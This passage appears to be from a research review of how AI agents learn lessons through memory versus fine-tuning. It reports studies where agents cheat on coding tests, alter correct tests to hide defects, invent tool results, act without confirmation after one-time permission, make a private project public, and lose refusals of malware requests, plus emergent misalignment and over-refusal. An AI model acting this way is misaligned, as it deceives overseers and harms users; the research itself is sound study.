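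They also tried to train the skill of learning norms by fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning on some norms and testing it on others from the same family. The best training task combined choosing permitted actions with judging other characters' actions, and raised success from 0.0% to 13.7%. Even then, the model barely revised its beliefs after watching others. A larger model might gain more, but this result gives little reason to expect weight updates to fix the problem.

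### Norms stored as text

*Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (Liu, Reichart and Korhonen, 2026) uses real norms drawn from sources on China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. In each conversation, a small language model tries to get something from a character played by a larger model. It can succeed only by observing the relevant custom, which nobody explains. A judge model then gives a score of −1, 0 or 1. In the most successful setup, the small model next writes down the norms it infers applied, such as presenting a business card with both hands. In later conversations, it receives the norms it recorded after the two most similar earlier conversations.

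All six models improved with these notes. The average score rose from 0.13 to 0.34 for Gemma4-E4B, the best of them, and from −0.17 to 0.01 for Qwen3-8B. Much of this improvement came from repeated scenarios. In scenarios they had not seen, the two models gained 0.12 and 0.06, so the notes carried over to new situations, but weakly. A memory that the model updated after every turn of the conversation worked less well and lowered the scores of both Llama models. Liu and colleagues think such frequent updates pick up noise.

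Liu and colleagues conclude that the models differed more in how well they followed norms than in how well they inferred them. The two Gemma models wrote norms about equally close to the true ones, yet with their notes the larger model scored 0.34 and the smaller one 0.16. The Qwen models do not fit this pattern, because the smaller one scored slightly higher, 0.05 against 0.01. If the conclusion holds, it is the reverse of the result in NormGym, probably because the customs in their study were easier to infer and the models were less able to act on what they had written. The customs were familiar enough for a model to partly recall, and the models had at most about 8 billion weights. The evidence about inference is also fairly weak, because Liu and colleagues measured closeness by comparing embeddings, which would probably rate "use both hands" and "never use both hands" as close.

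A small additional test used 15 scenarios based on invented norms, such as paying respect to children in all situations. Memory raised Gemma4-E4B's score from −0.42 to −0.03. This suggests the notes do more than remind the model of customs it already knows, although a score near zero means it still broke the norms about as often as it followed them.

### How firmly a learned trade-off holds

A precedent in Horty's model takes full effect at once, whereas a habit forms gradually. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a mathematical model of habit in which an agent must choose between completing its task and following a rule. For each kind of situation, the agent counts how often its environment has rewarded each choice, and it makes each choice in proportion to those counts. If people approve of overwriting in 20% of cases of one kind, the agent ends up overwriting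 in 20% of them. If they never approve, the rate falls toward zero.

Suppose people have rewarded asking n_H times and have never rewarded overwriting. The agent then moves to a setting where an automatic scorer checks only that the forecast went out, and so rewards overwriting every time. After n such rewards, its probability of overwriting is

f = (α + n) / (α + β + n_H + n)

where α and β set its starting tendency. With both at 1, it begins at 50%. A single complaint brings the rate down only to 33%, whereas in the reason model one complaint would have ruled out overwriting in every matching case. After 100 complaints the rate is about 1%.

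Longer experience makes the habit harder to reverse, but it does much less to prevent a first lapse. Brennan and colleagues calculated both, assuming that an evaluator checks one decision each time the situation comes up:

| Memory | Times people rewarded asking | Rewards for overwriting until the agent overwrites at least half the time | Until a first violation is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
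| Counts everything | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Counts everything | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Counts everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Favors recent events | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Favors recent events | No limit | 7 | 5 |

The first violation comes early because it can happen while the agent is still more likely to ask than to overwrite. Even a small probability of overwriting will produce a lapse if the situation comes up often enough, and that probability keeps rising. Running many copies brings the first violation sooner. If 100 copies act at once, each already rewarded 1,000 times for asking, the formula makes a first violation likely after 4 exposures instead of 37.

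This learner is an idealization that counts outcomes, and nobody has shown that language models behave like it. Brennan and colleagues found that memory and the training target also mattered in small neural networks, but they do not claim that the same mechanisms govern deployed models. The formula also assumes that people's rewards reflect good judgment, but an environment that rewards bad conduct would instill it just as firmly.

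The last two rows of the table assume that each new event moves the agent 10% of the way toward the latest outcome. Seven contrary rewards undo such an agent's good record, however long it is. Agents that store text can lose what they learned even more abruptly. If an agent keeps only its last few lessons, as Reflexion does, a few new lessons about speed could replace everything it had learned about asking.

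## How far does a lesson carry beyond the case that taught it?

A lesson can be too narrow and too broad at once. The reflection "Always ask before changing an existing file" doesn't cover changing a colleague's calendar entry, yet it makes the agent ask needlessly before editing its own old draft. Fixing one error can make the other worse, so an experiment that tests for only one cannot show that a lesson has the right breadth.

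### The same facts in context and in the weights

Suppose a model trains on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", where both the person and the film are invented. The model can then say who Daphne Barrington is, but it usually cannot name the film's director. Berglund and colleagues called this failure the reversal curse.

The reversal curse happens because training on a sentence that gives a director's name and then the film makes the film more likely after the name. It does not directly make the name more likely after the film, which the model needs to name the director. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) describes a 2024 proof that, in a simplified one-layer model, training pushes the probability of the film given the name toward one, while the probability of the name given the film never rises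 above that of a random guess.

A model with the sentence in its context can usually use it in either direction. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared this with fine-tuning. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same documents either in its context or as fine-tuning data, then asked the same questions. In one test, the model had to match a description to one of four invented celebrities. It was almost always right with the documents in context but almost always wrong after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model did much worse than guessing because it tended to pick names that had come at the end of training sentences, whatever the question was.

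Learning from context also worked much better for syllogisms, such as inferring from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp. The advantage was smaller for comparisons between nonsense creatures ("femp are more dangerous than glon").

The advantage of context over fine-tuning had limits. One dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. Fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals here, probably because the model could use related facts to infer the answer. A model that has learned that eagles have wings has some reason to connect eagles with birds, even if it never saw that connection stated in the direction being tested. The hardest questions were about categories for which the documents gave only the parent category, and context barely helped with these. The model also did worse with very long contexts,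 so for the largest datasets Lampinen and colleagues included only an eighth of the documents. They tested a single model, which is now old, and their nonsense words may have made the documents harder to use in context than ordinary text would be.

To address this, they had the model reason about the documents before training, writing out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the larger set often worked as well as or better than putting the original documents in context.

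A developer could try the same with the complaint about the spreadsheet. The model might write that the complaint also applies to a colleague's calendar entries but not to the agent's own drafts, and the developer would then train on both statements. A person could check them first, but any wrong inference they missed would go into the weights too. Training would also leave out any implication that neither the model nor the developer thought of.

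More recent work suggests that each implication may need its own training. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied methods that reduce the reversal curse by hiding parts of a sentence and training the model to fill them in. On the invented celebrities, one such method raised reversal accuracy from near zero to 45.0%, and a model that could read text in both directions reached 86.4%. But when training never required the model to fill in the name, accuracy fell to zero, both here and on two other datasets.

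Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity for a fact and for its reverse. The two were far apart, and a simple classifier found no distinctive relation between them. This suggests that the models had stored two separate facts instead of one fact they could use in both directions, although the classifier could have missed a more complicated relation.

### Details that nobody needed at the time

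An experience can also contain information that only becomes useful much later. In the 1920s and 1930s, psychologists found that rats that were not hungry walked past food in a maze, but ran straight to it when hungry on a later visit. They called this latent learning.

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) built a similar test for artificial agents in *Latent learning*. They trained an agent to go to 15 of the 20 objects in each maze. It passed the other five many times but never had to go to them. When one of those five became the goal, the agent did much worse than on the 15. Putting records of earlier visits into its context helped significantly, though it still did far better on the goals it had trained for.

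For the file agent, this is a reason to keep the whole episode. Suppose the record of the incident mentions that a script in the finance department reads the spreadsheet every night. That detail has nothing to do with the complaint, but it matters a great deal when someone asks the agent to rename the file. The agent can find the detail in the stored episode, but not in the reflection "Ask before changing files you do not own". An update that taught the agent to ask first would probably not let it recall the script either.

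The agent also has to find the right episode and know how to use it. In these experiments, the software always supplied at least one relevant record, which no real retrieval system can guarantee. When the models' training included no examples of using one part of a text to answer a question about another, a relevant record raised accuracy on held-out reversals to only about 12%.

### Retrieval, training, and training to use retrieval

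These results suggest training an agent to use its episodes. Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, compared this with retrieval alone and fine-tuning alone, using household tasks in ALFWorld and school science tasks in ScienceWorld, a similar text game. They trained agents on the easy kinds of task and kept the hard kinds for testing. For example, an agent might train on cleaning objects and then have to heat one.

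The fine-tuned agents learned from successful runs by a scripted expert, through a low-rank adapter. In the last condition in the table, every training example also came with two retrieved episodes, so that the agent could learn to draw on them. These are the results for Ministral 3-8B, an open model:

| Success rate (%) | Household, trained kinds | Household, new kinds | Science, trained kinds | Science, new kinds |
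|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval only | 54.8 | 47.5 | 43.5 | 18.8 |
| Fine-tuning only | 98.6 | 34.4 | 38.8 | 15.6 |
| Fine-tuning, with retrieval added afterwards | 97.3 | 67.2 | 54.1 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning with retrieved episodes | 97.3 | 88.5 | 58.8 | 42.2 |

Fine-tuning alone made the agent almost perfect at the household tasks it had practised, but it failed about two thirds of the new ones. Training with episodes kept it almost perfect on the practised tasks and fixed most of the failures on new ones. The other three models showed the same pattern on household tasks, where training with episodes raised success on new kinds of task from 2–23% to 74–92%. On science tasks, one of these three models, Gemma 3-4B, did not improve on new kinds of task.

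The comparison favors retrieval because the store contained expert runs of the new kinds of task, while the weights had not been trained on them. Ferraz and colleagues found that the untrained Ministral model succeeded on 47.0% of the new household tasks when given two episodes of the new kinds, 11.5% when given two of the easy kinds, and none when given no episodes. Much of retrieval's success therefore came from finding a close case. An agent whose store contains only the spreadsheet incident may get little help from it when a calendar entry is in the way.

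A close case could help even when it was a failure. In another test, the agent that had trained with episodes retried each task with only the record of its own first attempt. On the new household tasks, all 61 first attempts had failed, but seeing them substantially improved the agent's second attempts. On the science tasks, seeing its own attempts made the agent perform worse.

### Narrow training, broad misconduct

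The best-known case of a lesson that spreads too far is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The users in these examples had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not warn them. The resulting model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming, where it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

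*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two controls in that experiment. One model trained on secure answers to the same requests. The other trained on the same insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither model became broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that insecure code implies bad intentions only when nobody has asked for it.

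If that is right, the context of an action in the training data affects what the model learns from it. A command that overwrites a spreadsheet could teach a worse lesson if the agent ignored the colleague's edits than if a user had said that the folder holds disposable copies. A training set that keeps the commands but drops the conversation would not distinguish the two cases.

Dubiński and colleagues later repeated the control and found that it can produce misaligned answers when the test questions are worded like the training requests, with a mention of class materials and a note that the purpose is legitimate. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on the educational data gave misaligned answers to these questions 7.1% of the time, compared with nearly zero for ordinary questions. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%. Versions of GPT-4.1 trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording.

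They also built a dataset in which the bad behavior depended on the subject. One fifth of its recipes were for fish and contained poison, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. GPT-4o, after training on it, gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The lesson had spread well beyond recipes while staying near the sea, and a tester who asked only general questions would have missed it. (Whether developers can prevent or reverse such effects is a separate problem.)

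### Why it spreads

Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that a model learns many characters from human writing, and narrow bad data strengthens a malicious one. Another is that the model learns from the intentions its training data implies. A third is that training favors a general tendency to do harm because this seems easier for a model to learn than a tendency to do harm only in code. Some researchers also suspect catastrophic forgetting of the model's earlier safety training, which would expose behavior that the safety training had suppressed.

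Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that bad behavior spreads beyond its training data by ordinary generalization, and spreads more to similar prompts. They measured how close each of 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations was to the bad training data in the original model's internal activity. Then they fine-tuned the model and had another model rate how evil its answers were. Prompts closer to the training data tended to draw more evil answers. The rank correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that closer prompts always drew more evil answers. Individual prompts are probably less predictable than this suggests, because the figure uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and the layer of each model that gave the best result.

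If the same malicious character lies behind every case of misalignment, different kinds of bad data should push a model's internal activity in similar directions. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions for bad medical advice and bad financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (−0.04). The model that had learned bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Suppressing the bad-medical-advice direction lowered that rate to 1.3%, while suppressing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%.

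This is good evidence against a single character that switches on everywhere. But similarity explains only where the bad answers appear, not why insecure code leads to praise for Nazis instead of, say, careless grammar. Some version of the character or intentions account could still explain that.

Li and colleagues also put eight evil answers to general questions into the context of models they had not fine-tuned. Across four models, the answers to 2,000 other prompts then scored 17.5 out of 100 for evil, against 27.7 after fine-tuning on insecure code, and they were no milder when the prompts were less related to insecure code. The comparison is uneven because the eight examples were openly evil and covered broad subjects, while the training data was narrow. The result still shows that bad examples in an agent's context can affect unrelated requests. Li and colleagues also cite a 2026 study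 by Afonin and colleagues, which found that even narrow examples in context can produce broad misalignment.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the amount of training also matters. In most cases, the better a model had learned the narrow data, the more misaligned it became elsewhere. They tried several learning-rate schedules on a dataset of bad financial advice, looking for a version of the model that had learned the advice equally well but behaved better in general, and found no meaningful example. The model's internal activity on a question before this training predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in later scores, which fits the similarity account but leaves at least half of the variation unexplained.

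### How much it spreads depends on the questions

Most studies measure emergent misalignment with a few open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and report the share of bad answers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, replaced this with 3,202 test items on eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out items on the subject of the training data and compared each model with its state before fine-tuning. For each behavior they report

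Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate of bad answers before training and r′ the rate afterwards. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means that every answer became bad.

They trained eight open models on 13 datasets each. The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Ministral's score may partly reflect lost ability, because the model also dropped 6.7 points on tests of general competence. Qwen's score may reflect the method, because the adapter reached the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers.

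The insecure-code dataset scored 0.00 on the eight original questions, averaged over the eight models, but it raised discrimination by 0.18 on the larger test. A developer who relied on the original questions would therefore have concluded that the training had done no harm. The well-known effect tends to grow as a model learns the data better, so it may not have appeared here because Domingues and colleagues used a single pass through the data at a low learning rate. Among pairs of fine-tuned models that scored exactly the same on the original questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior.

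### Remembered traits in unrelated tool calls

Text memories can influence unrelated tasks even without bad data. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless facts about a user's private life and then an unrelated professional task. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent has to merge a large product catalog using a tool that offers either a quick or a comprehensive data check. With the memory in its context, the agent may choose the quick check.

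They built 105 such scenarios around five traits: impatience, thrift, a taste for simplicity, comfort with risk, and self-reliance. For each scenario, they measured the share of important settings for which the agent made a worse choice with memories than without them. Across eight models, the average share ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 with memories of the trait, and from 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories of the same length and style.

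The scenarios are close to a worst case, because a model rewrote each one up to four times to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. The figures therefore do not show how often drift occurs in ordinary use. Some of the drift also came from shared words, such as "quick" in both a memory about reading and the name of a setting. When Dabas and colleagues swapped memories between scenarios so that these words no longer matched, 85% of the drift remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4.

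Real tools are vulnerable too. An automatic scan of 6,062 public tools flagged 10% as having settings that a trait could influence, and the researchers caused drift in 42 of the 50 flagged tools they tried. In one case, memories of a relaxed attitude to risk led the agent to make a private code project public, even though the project contained software subject to health-privacy law.

Part of the mechanism appears to be that the model treats a fact about the user as an order. In Llama-3.3-70B, memories of a trait shifted internal activity in the same direction as an instruction to behave that way. Pushing the activity back restored the right setting in 49 of 66 cases.

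Memory software can make reflections more likely to become too broad. When the agents stored what they had learned through three common memory systems, drift remained well above the neutral level. The systems often removed the personal setting and kept only a general preference. "She skims novels on holiday" can turn into "The user prefers speed," and the model that reads this later has no record that it was about novels.

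Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced its share of worse settings from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above its neutral rate of 0.07. A separate filter removed every misleading memory from these scenarios, but on 50 harder cases it kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones. A stricter filter might well have blocked more irrelevant memories, but it could also have removed lessons the agent needed.

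### From facts and tasks to values

Fine-tuning carries misconduct from code to medical advice, but it doesn't enable a model to recall a fact when the sentence stating it is reversed. Recalling the fact requires one particular name, which training made likely only after certain words. Misconduct can take thousands of forms, so a slight general push toward harmful answers will show up on many questions, since the model uses the same weights to answer them. Training on the file incident might likewise make an agent more hesitant about many things and still leave it unable to work out that a calendar entry belongs to someone else.

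Text in the context seems to have nearly the opposite strengths. A model can draw conclusions from it that nobody wrote down, provided that the software retrieves the text and the model can use it. But the model can also apply the text where it doesn't belong, so that a remark about novels affects a product catalog. The evidence therefore favors text when a lesson has implications that nobody can list in advance, but it doesn't clearly favor either text or training for keeping a lesson out of situations where it doesn't belong.

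Applying these findings to values takes some inference. Most of the experiments tested facts, household tasks or tool settings. The self-reliance scenarios come closer because they test whether an agent skips a human approval step, but the memory in them was irrelevant by design. The studies of emergent misalignment also come closer, but they mostly begin with bad data and score answers to questions rather than conduct during a task. None of these studies taught agents the same sound lesson, such as leaving other people's work alone, separately through training, episodes and reflections, and then counted both the cases where agents failed to apply it and the cases where they applied it wrongly. The idea that a stored episode would extend such a value further than training therefore rests largely on experiments with invented celebrities and simulated kitchens.

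## Does harmless experience weaken values the agent already has?

Most of an agent's work raises no question of values. The file agent might send forty reports in a row without once finding a colleague's file in the way, and it isn't obvious why that should affect its habit of asking first. Two studies looked at a similar question using a different disposition, the refusal of harmful requests. In both, agents became less safe as they gained experience of harmless work. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied weight updates and memory in one paper. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, studied only memory but ran better controls. (They are a different group from the one behind ExpeL.)

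### Self-training on coding problems

In a training method called Absolute Zero, a model writes coding problems, tries to solve them, and learns by reinforcement from the results of running code to check its answers. Shao and colleagues compared four open models trained this way with their original versions. They sent every model the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test, and also sent the two coding models 160 requests to write malware.

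| Before → after self-training (%) | Safe responses, HarmBench | Refusals, malware requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

The training worked as intended. Coder-7B's accuracy on one mathematics test, for example, rose from 54.0% to 72.6%. But the same model went from refusing 50 of the 160 malware requests to refusing one.

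The researchers found nothing harmful in the problems and solutions that the model had trained on. The model had apparently lost part of its earlier safety training, which would be catastrophic forgetting. When they tried supervised fine-tuning on the correct solutions from self-play, Coder-7B's safe rate fell even further, to 52.25%. This fits the earlier evidence that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning.

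A computer-use agent also became less safe after training on tasks chosen to address its own failures. Its rate of unsafe actions on 140 risky tasks rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. For example, it had refused to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers, but after training it opened an image editor and began the task.

Shao and colleagues tried to repair the 7B model by training it further on 1,000 examples from a safety dataset. Its safe rate on HarmBench had fallen from 64.0% to 59.5%, and the repair raised it to 62.75%, regaining 13 of the 18 safe responses it had lost. The repair needed data that people had chosen, and the experiment gives no evidence that it would survive another round of self-training.

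### Strategies from finished work

To test learning from memory, Shao and colleagues used a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked on 50 real software problems over three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. Its success rate on those problems rose from 46% to 60%. The researchers then put the strategies into the agent's context and sent it the 160 malware requests.

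With the same weights, the agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies but only 54.4% with them. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with the strategies, the agent neither refused nor produced code that counted as a successful attack.

Part of this drop may come from the prompt around the memories. The original prompt said only that the model was a helpful coding assistant. The new one also told it to learn from successful past tasks and use their strategies to complete the current one. That instruction pushes the model toward completing the task even before it reads any strategy.

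A simple change to the prompt recovered some of the lost refusals. The researchers told the agent that its memories were "for reference only" and that it must decide independently from the current context. Refusals rose to 66.9% and successful attacks fell to 13.1%. The agent still solved 60% of the software problems, so the warning caused no measurable loss of skill. However, the agent still refused far less often than it had without memory.

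Memory may also have made agents slightly less honest. In another test, the researchers gave agents tasks that required a broken tool and counted how often the agents invented a result. With a store of old research plans from Memento, GPT-4.1 did so in 70% of cases, compared with 60% without it, and Qwen3-Coder in 73.3%, compared with 63.3%. This evidence is weak because each increase is only three cases out of 30.

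### The refund that earned a high rating

Shao and colleagues also simulated a customer-service agent whose memory grew as it worked. One copy of Qwen2.5-72B played the agent and another played the customers. After each conversation, an evaluator gave a score and written feedback, which went into the agent's memory. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested the agent on ten queries.

The agent's conduct was stable until about round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. After that, it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings.

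A controlled version of the test used memories written by the researchers. In one of the 40 cases, the memory recorded that refunds had satisfied customers 99.5% of the time and explaining company policy only 2% of the time. When a customer asked what the exchange policy was, Gemini 2.5 Pro refunded the customer's latest order. In another case, the memory showed that patients disliked advice to go to the emergency room, and the same model told a user who had been shot in the chest to rest and breathe deeply. In one run, a judge model marked Gemini 2.5 Pro's response as inappropriate in 39 of the 40 cases and GPT-5's in 14. Without memory, no model gave an unsafe response. Telling the models to treat memories only as references cut the average rate of such responses from 71.8% to 51.4%.

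This experience is hard to call harmless, because the ratings rewarded bad decisions. The results are closer to those for the agent that learns to overwrite files because a scorer checks only whether the forecast went out. They show that an agent can learn a bad habit from ratings, but they don't show that ordinary successful work is enough to weaken a good one.

### A memory of harmless tasks only

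Zhao and colleagues removed this problem by filling memory only with experience from benign tasks. Their agents worked through 812 tasks on simulated websites or 269 in a simulated household. A system called Agent Workflow Memory turned the experience into reusable procedures, which the agents then had in their context during three safety tests. These are the shares of harmful tasks on which the agents behaved unsafely:

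| Before → after adding memory (%) | BrowserART (web) | Agent-SafetyBench (web) | SafeAgentBench (household) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
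| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

Some of these differences are small. The rise for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, amounts to only six of BrowserART's 100 tasks. But all 21 comparisons went in the same direction, which would be very unlikely if memory had no effect. The agents also became less safe with ReasoningBank, which adds written lessons as the agent works.

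Long prompts can make models less reliable regardless of content, so Zhao and colleagues ran a control. They removed ReasoningBank's lessons and padded the standing instructions to the same average length. On BrowserART, GPT-4o behaved unsafely on 37% of tasks without memory, 51% with the lessons and 38% with the padding. The figures for DeepSeek-V3.2 were 48%, 64% and 49%. In the household setting, Claude Sonnet 4.5's unsafe rate fell slightly with the padding, from 30.1% to 26.8%, but rose to 36.8% with the lessons.

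This is good evidence that length was not the cause, but weaker evidence about which part of the added text mattered. Before making a plan, the agent in the paper's printed household examples also had to discuss whether it wanted to use each memory. One agent, asked to light a candle and put it in a cabinet, began by explaining that its lesson about "activating key components" applied because the candle had to be lit, so it was already planning the task during this discussion. The control seems to have removed the instruction to discuss memories along with the lessons, so it can't separate their effects.

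GPT-4o also became less safe on web tasks when it retrieved more lessons, even though each one was harmless. On household tasks, Qwen3-14B did worse with seven or nine lessons than with one or three.

### Memories of acting, never of stopping

Zhao and colleagues think the cause is a bias toward action. The agent succeeds at harmless tasks by going ahead, so a memory built from them contains many examples of how to proceed and none of when to stop. After sending forty reports, the file agent would have forty records of sending a report and none of waiting for permission.

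To check this, three annotators read cases where adding memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one and chose the main cause of each. In some cases, the memory described an action that is safe only in the right circumstances, such as lighting something. In others, it contained generic advice about completing tasks. For example, one agent was asked to open a cabinet and break a window. Its memories contained advice to find intermediate objects, follow a sequence of steps and use knowledge of the room, but nothing about breaking things. The agent planned a route to the window and broke it.

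In a third group of cases, the agent had previously failed to write its plan in a usable format, and the memory mainly fixed the format. These cases don't fit the explanation, because the agent had been safe through incompetence and had no good disposition for the memory to weaken. They made up 18% to 39% of the household changes, depending on the model, but at most 17% of those on BrowserART. The household figures therefore probably overstate how much the agents' values changed.

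### Remembering refusals

If agents become less safe because their memory lacks refusals, adding some should help. Zhao and colleagues mixed 50 harmful tasks into the agents' experience and controlled what the memory recorded. Agents whose memory showed them carrying out the harmful tasks later behaved even less safely than agents given only harmless tasks. Unsafe conduct rose much less when the memory recorded refusals, even if it also included some harmful tasks the agent had carried out.

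However, remembering refusals also led the agents to complete fewer harmless tasks. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to over-refusal, the tendency to turn down acceptable requests. That is plausible, but they measured only the agents' success rate on these tasks, not their refusal rate. The agents normally retrieved three memories at a time, so a remembered refusal could also have lowered success by taking the place of useful advice.

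Other work suggests that the trade-off is avoidable, at least for simple requests. *Membrane* (2026) added what it calls a contrastive safety memory to a guard, a system that screens requests for another model. False refusals fell by more than 40% on two tests made of harmless prompts that look harmful, while the share of harmful prompts blocked rose from 89.5% to 89.7%. In *RedDebate* (2025), models stored safety lessons from debates with each other and mostly did not start refusing safe prompts too often, though a hybrid form of memory caused problems for some models. Neither result covers long tasks in which an agent has to decide partway through whether to stop.

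The obvious approach for the file agent is to store both the complaint about the colleague's spreadsheet and a few occasions when the agent overwrote its own draft and nobody minded.

### Permission given once

Refusing to write malware is quite different from asking before overwriting a file. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested behavior much closer to the latter, with more recent models. An agent first worked on a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking. The agent finished the chore and wrote itself a note.

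In a new session, the agent received either that note or a transcript of the chore, together with a task where much more was at stake. Each task contained a reason to check with the user, which the agent could find by looking, and the standing instructions told it to be careful with irreversible actions. These are the rates at which it went ahead without asking in 100 scenarios from everyday life, such as housing, immigration and finance:

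| Acted without asking (%) | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 34 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 23 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11 | 14 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 17 | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The transcript is a stored episode and the note is a reflection, so this is a rare comparison of the two routes on the same experience. Reflections did more damage than transcripts in four of the five models. They often turned a remark about one chore into a standing rule, such as a note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions." The mechanism also differs from the one Zhao and colleagues propose, because here the user did give permission and the agent applied it too broadly.

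The newest models did best on this test, but they were not resistant in every experiment. In another, agents spent ten sessions updating outdated tests, which was the right thing to do, and then faced coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. Opus 4.8, which had been fairly resistant to the notes about permission, cheated in 29% of runs without its notes and 74% with them. Fable 5's rate barely changed, from 18% to 19%, but some runs reached a length limit and were counted as honest. Among the runs that finished, its rate rose from 22% to 34%.

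Liang and colleagues designed the permission scenarios to bring out harm, so the results do not show how often it would happen in ordinary use. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) criticize Shao's group for not tracing individual failures to particular updates. Their benchmark, *SEABench*, makes the cause of a failure clearer by running a learning agent and a copy that does not learn on the same tasks. But it also rewrites the tasks to find cases where only the learning agent fails, so it does not show how often harm would happen in ordinary use either. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that nobody has established how common this kind of drift is without an attacker. It recommends measuring this with a stream of ordinary tasks and a fixed set of safety tests. Zhao and colleagues' design comes fairly close, although simulated websites and kitchens are not a sample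 of what people ask agents to do.

### Gradual or abrupt?

Shao and colleagues conclude that drift through weight updates is gradual, while drift through memory can be abrupt. If so, monthly monitoring might catch a slow decline but miss a collapse that happens in an afternoon.

There is little evidence for the contrast. For weight updates, the researchers trained two 7B models for 200 steps, tested them every ten steps and drew smoothed curves through the results. Safety clearly declined, but smoothing would make even a sudden fall look fairly steady. For memory, they report one simulation of one agent with ten test queries, so a single changed answer moves the rate by ten percentage points. The logs make the account of the refund believable, but one run can't show that memory usually fails this way.

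Zhao and colleagues found a different pattern. Unsafe conduct rose quickly as the first lessons went into memory, then levelled off above its starting level. In a longer run with Qwen3-32B, it rose slowly, from about 52% to just over 55% across more than 800 tasks. No single incident caused the drift.

The way agents retrieve memories could explain both patterns. An agent that retrieves three lessons per task has a full set as soon as its memory holds three. After that, new experience can only change which three it sees, so most of the effect should come early. The customer-service agent also saw a success rate for each possible action. One high rating could make refunds look like the best choice for every customer, whatever else was in memory.

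The effect of additional sessions also varies between models. Liang and colleagues tested whether agents that had repaired outdated tests would later alter a correct test to hide a security fault or similar defect. Sonnet 5 did so in 3% of cases without memory and 54% after one repair session. Opus 4.7 went from 12% without memory to 11% after one session and 70% after five. Opus 4.8 reached 41% after ten sessions but only 18% after fifteen. Each figure is based on six sets of notes, so the decline in Opus 4.8 may just reflect what the agent happened to write.

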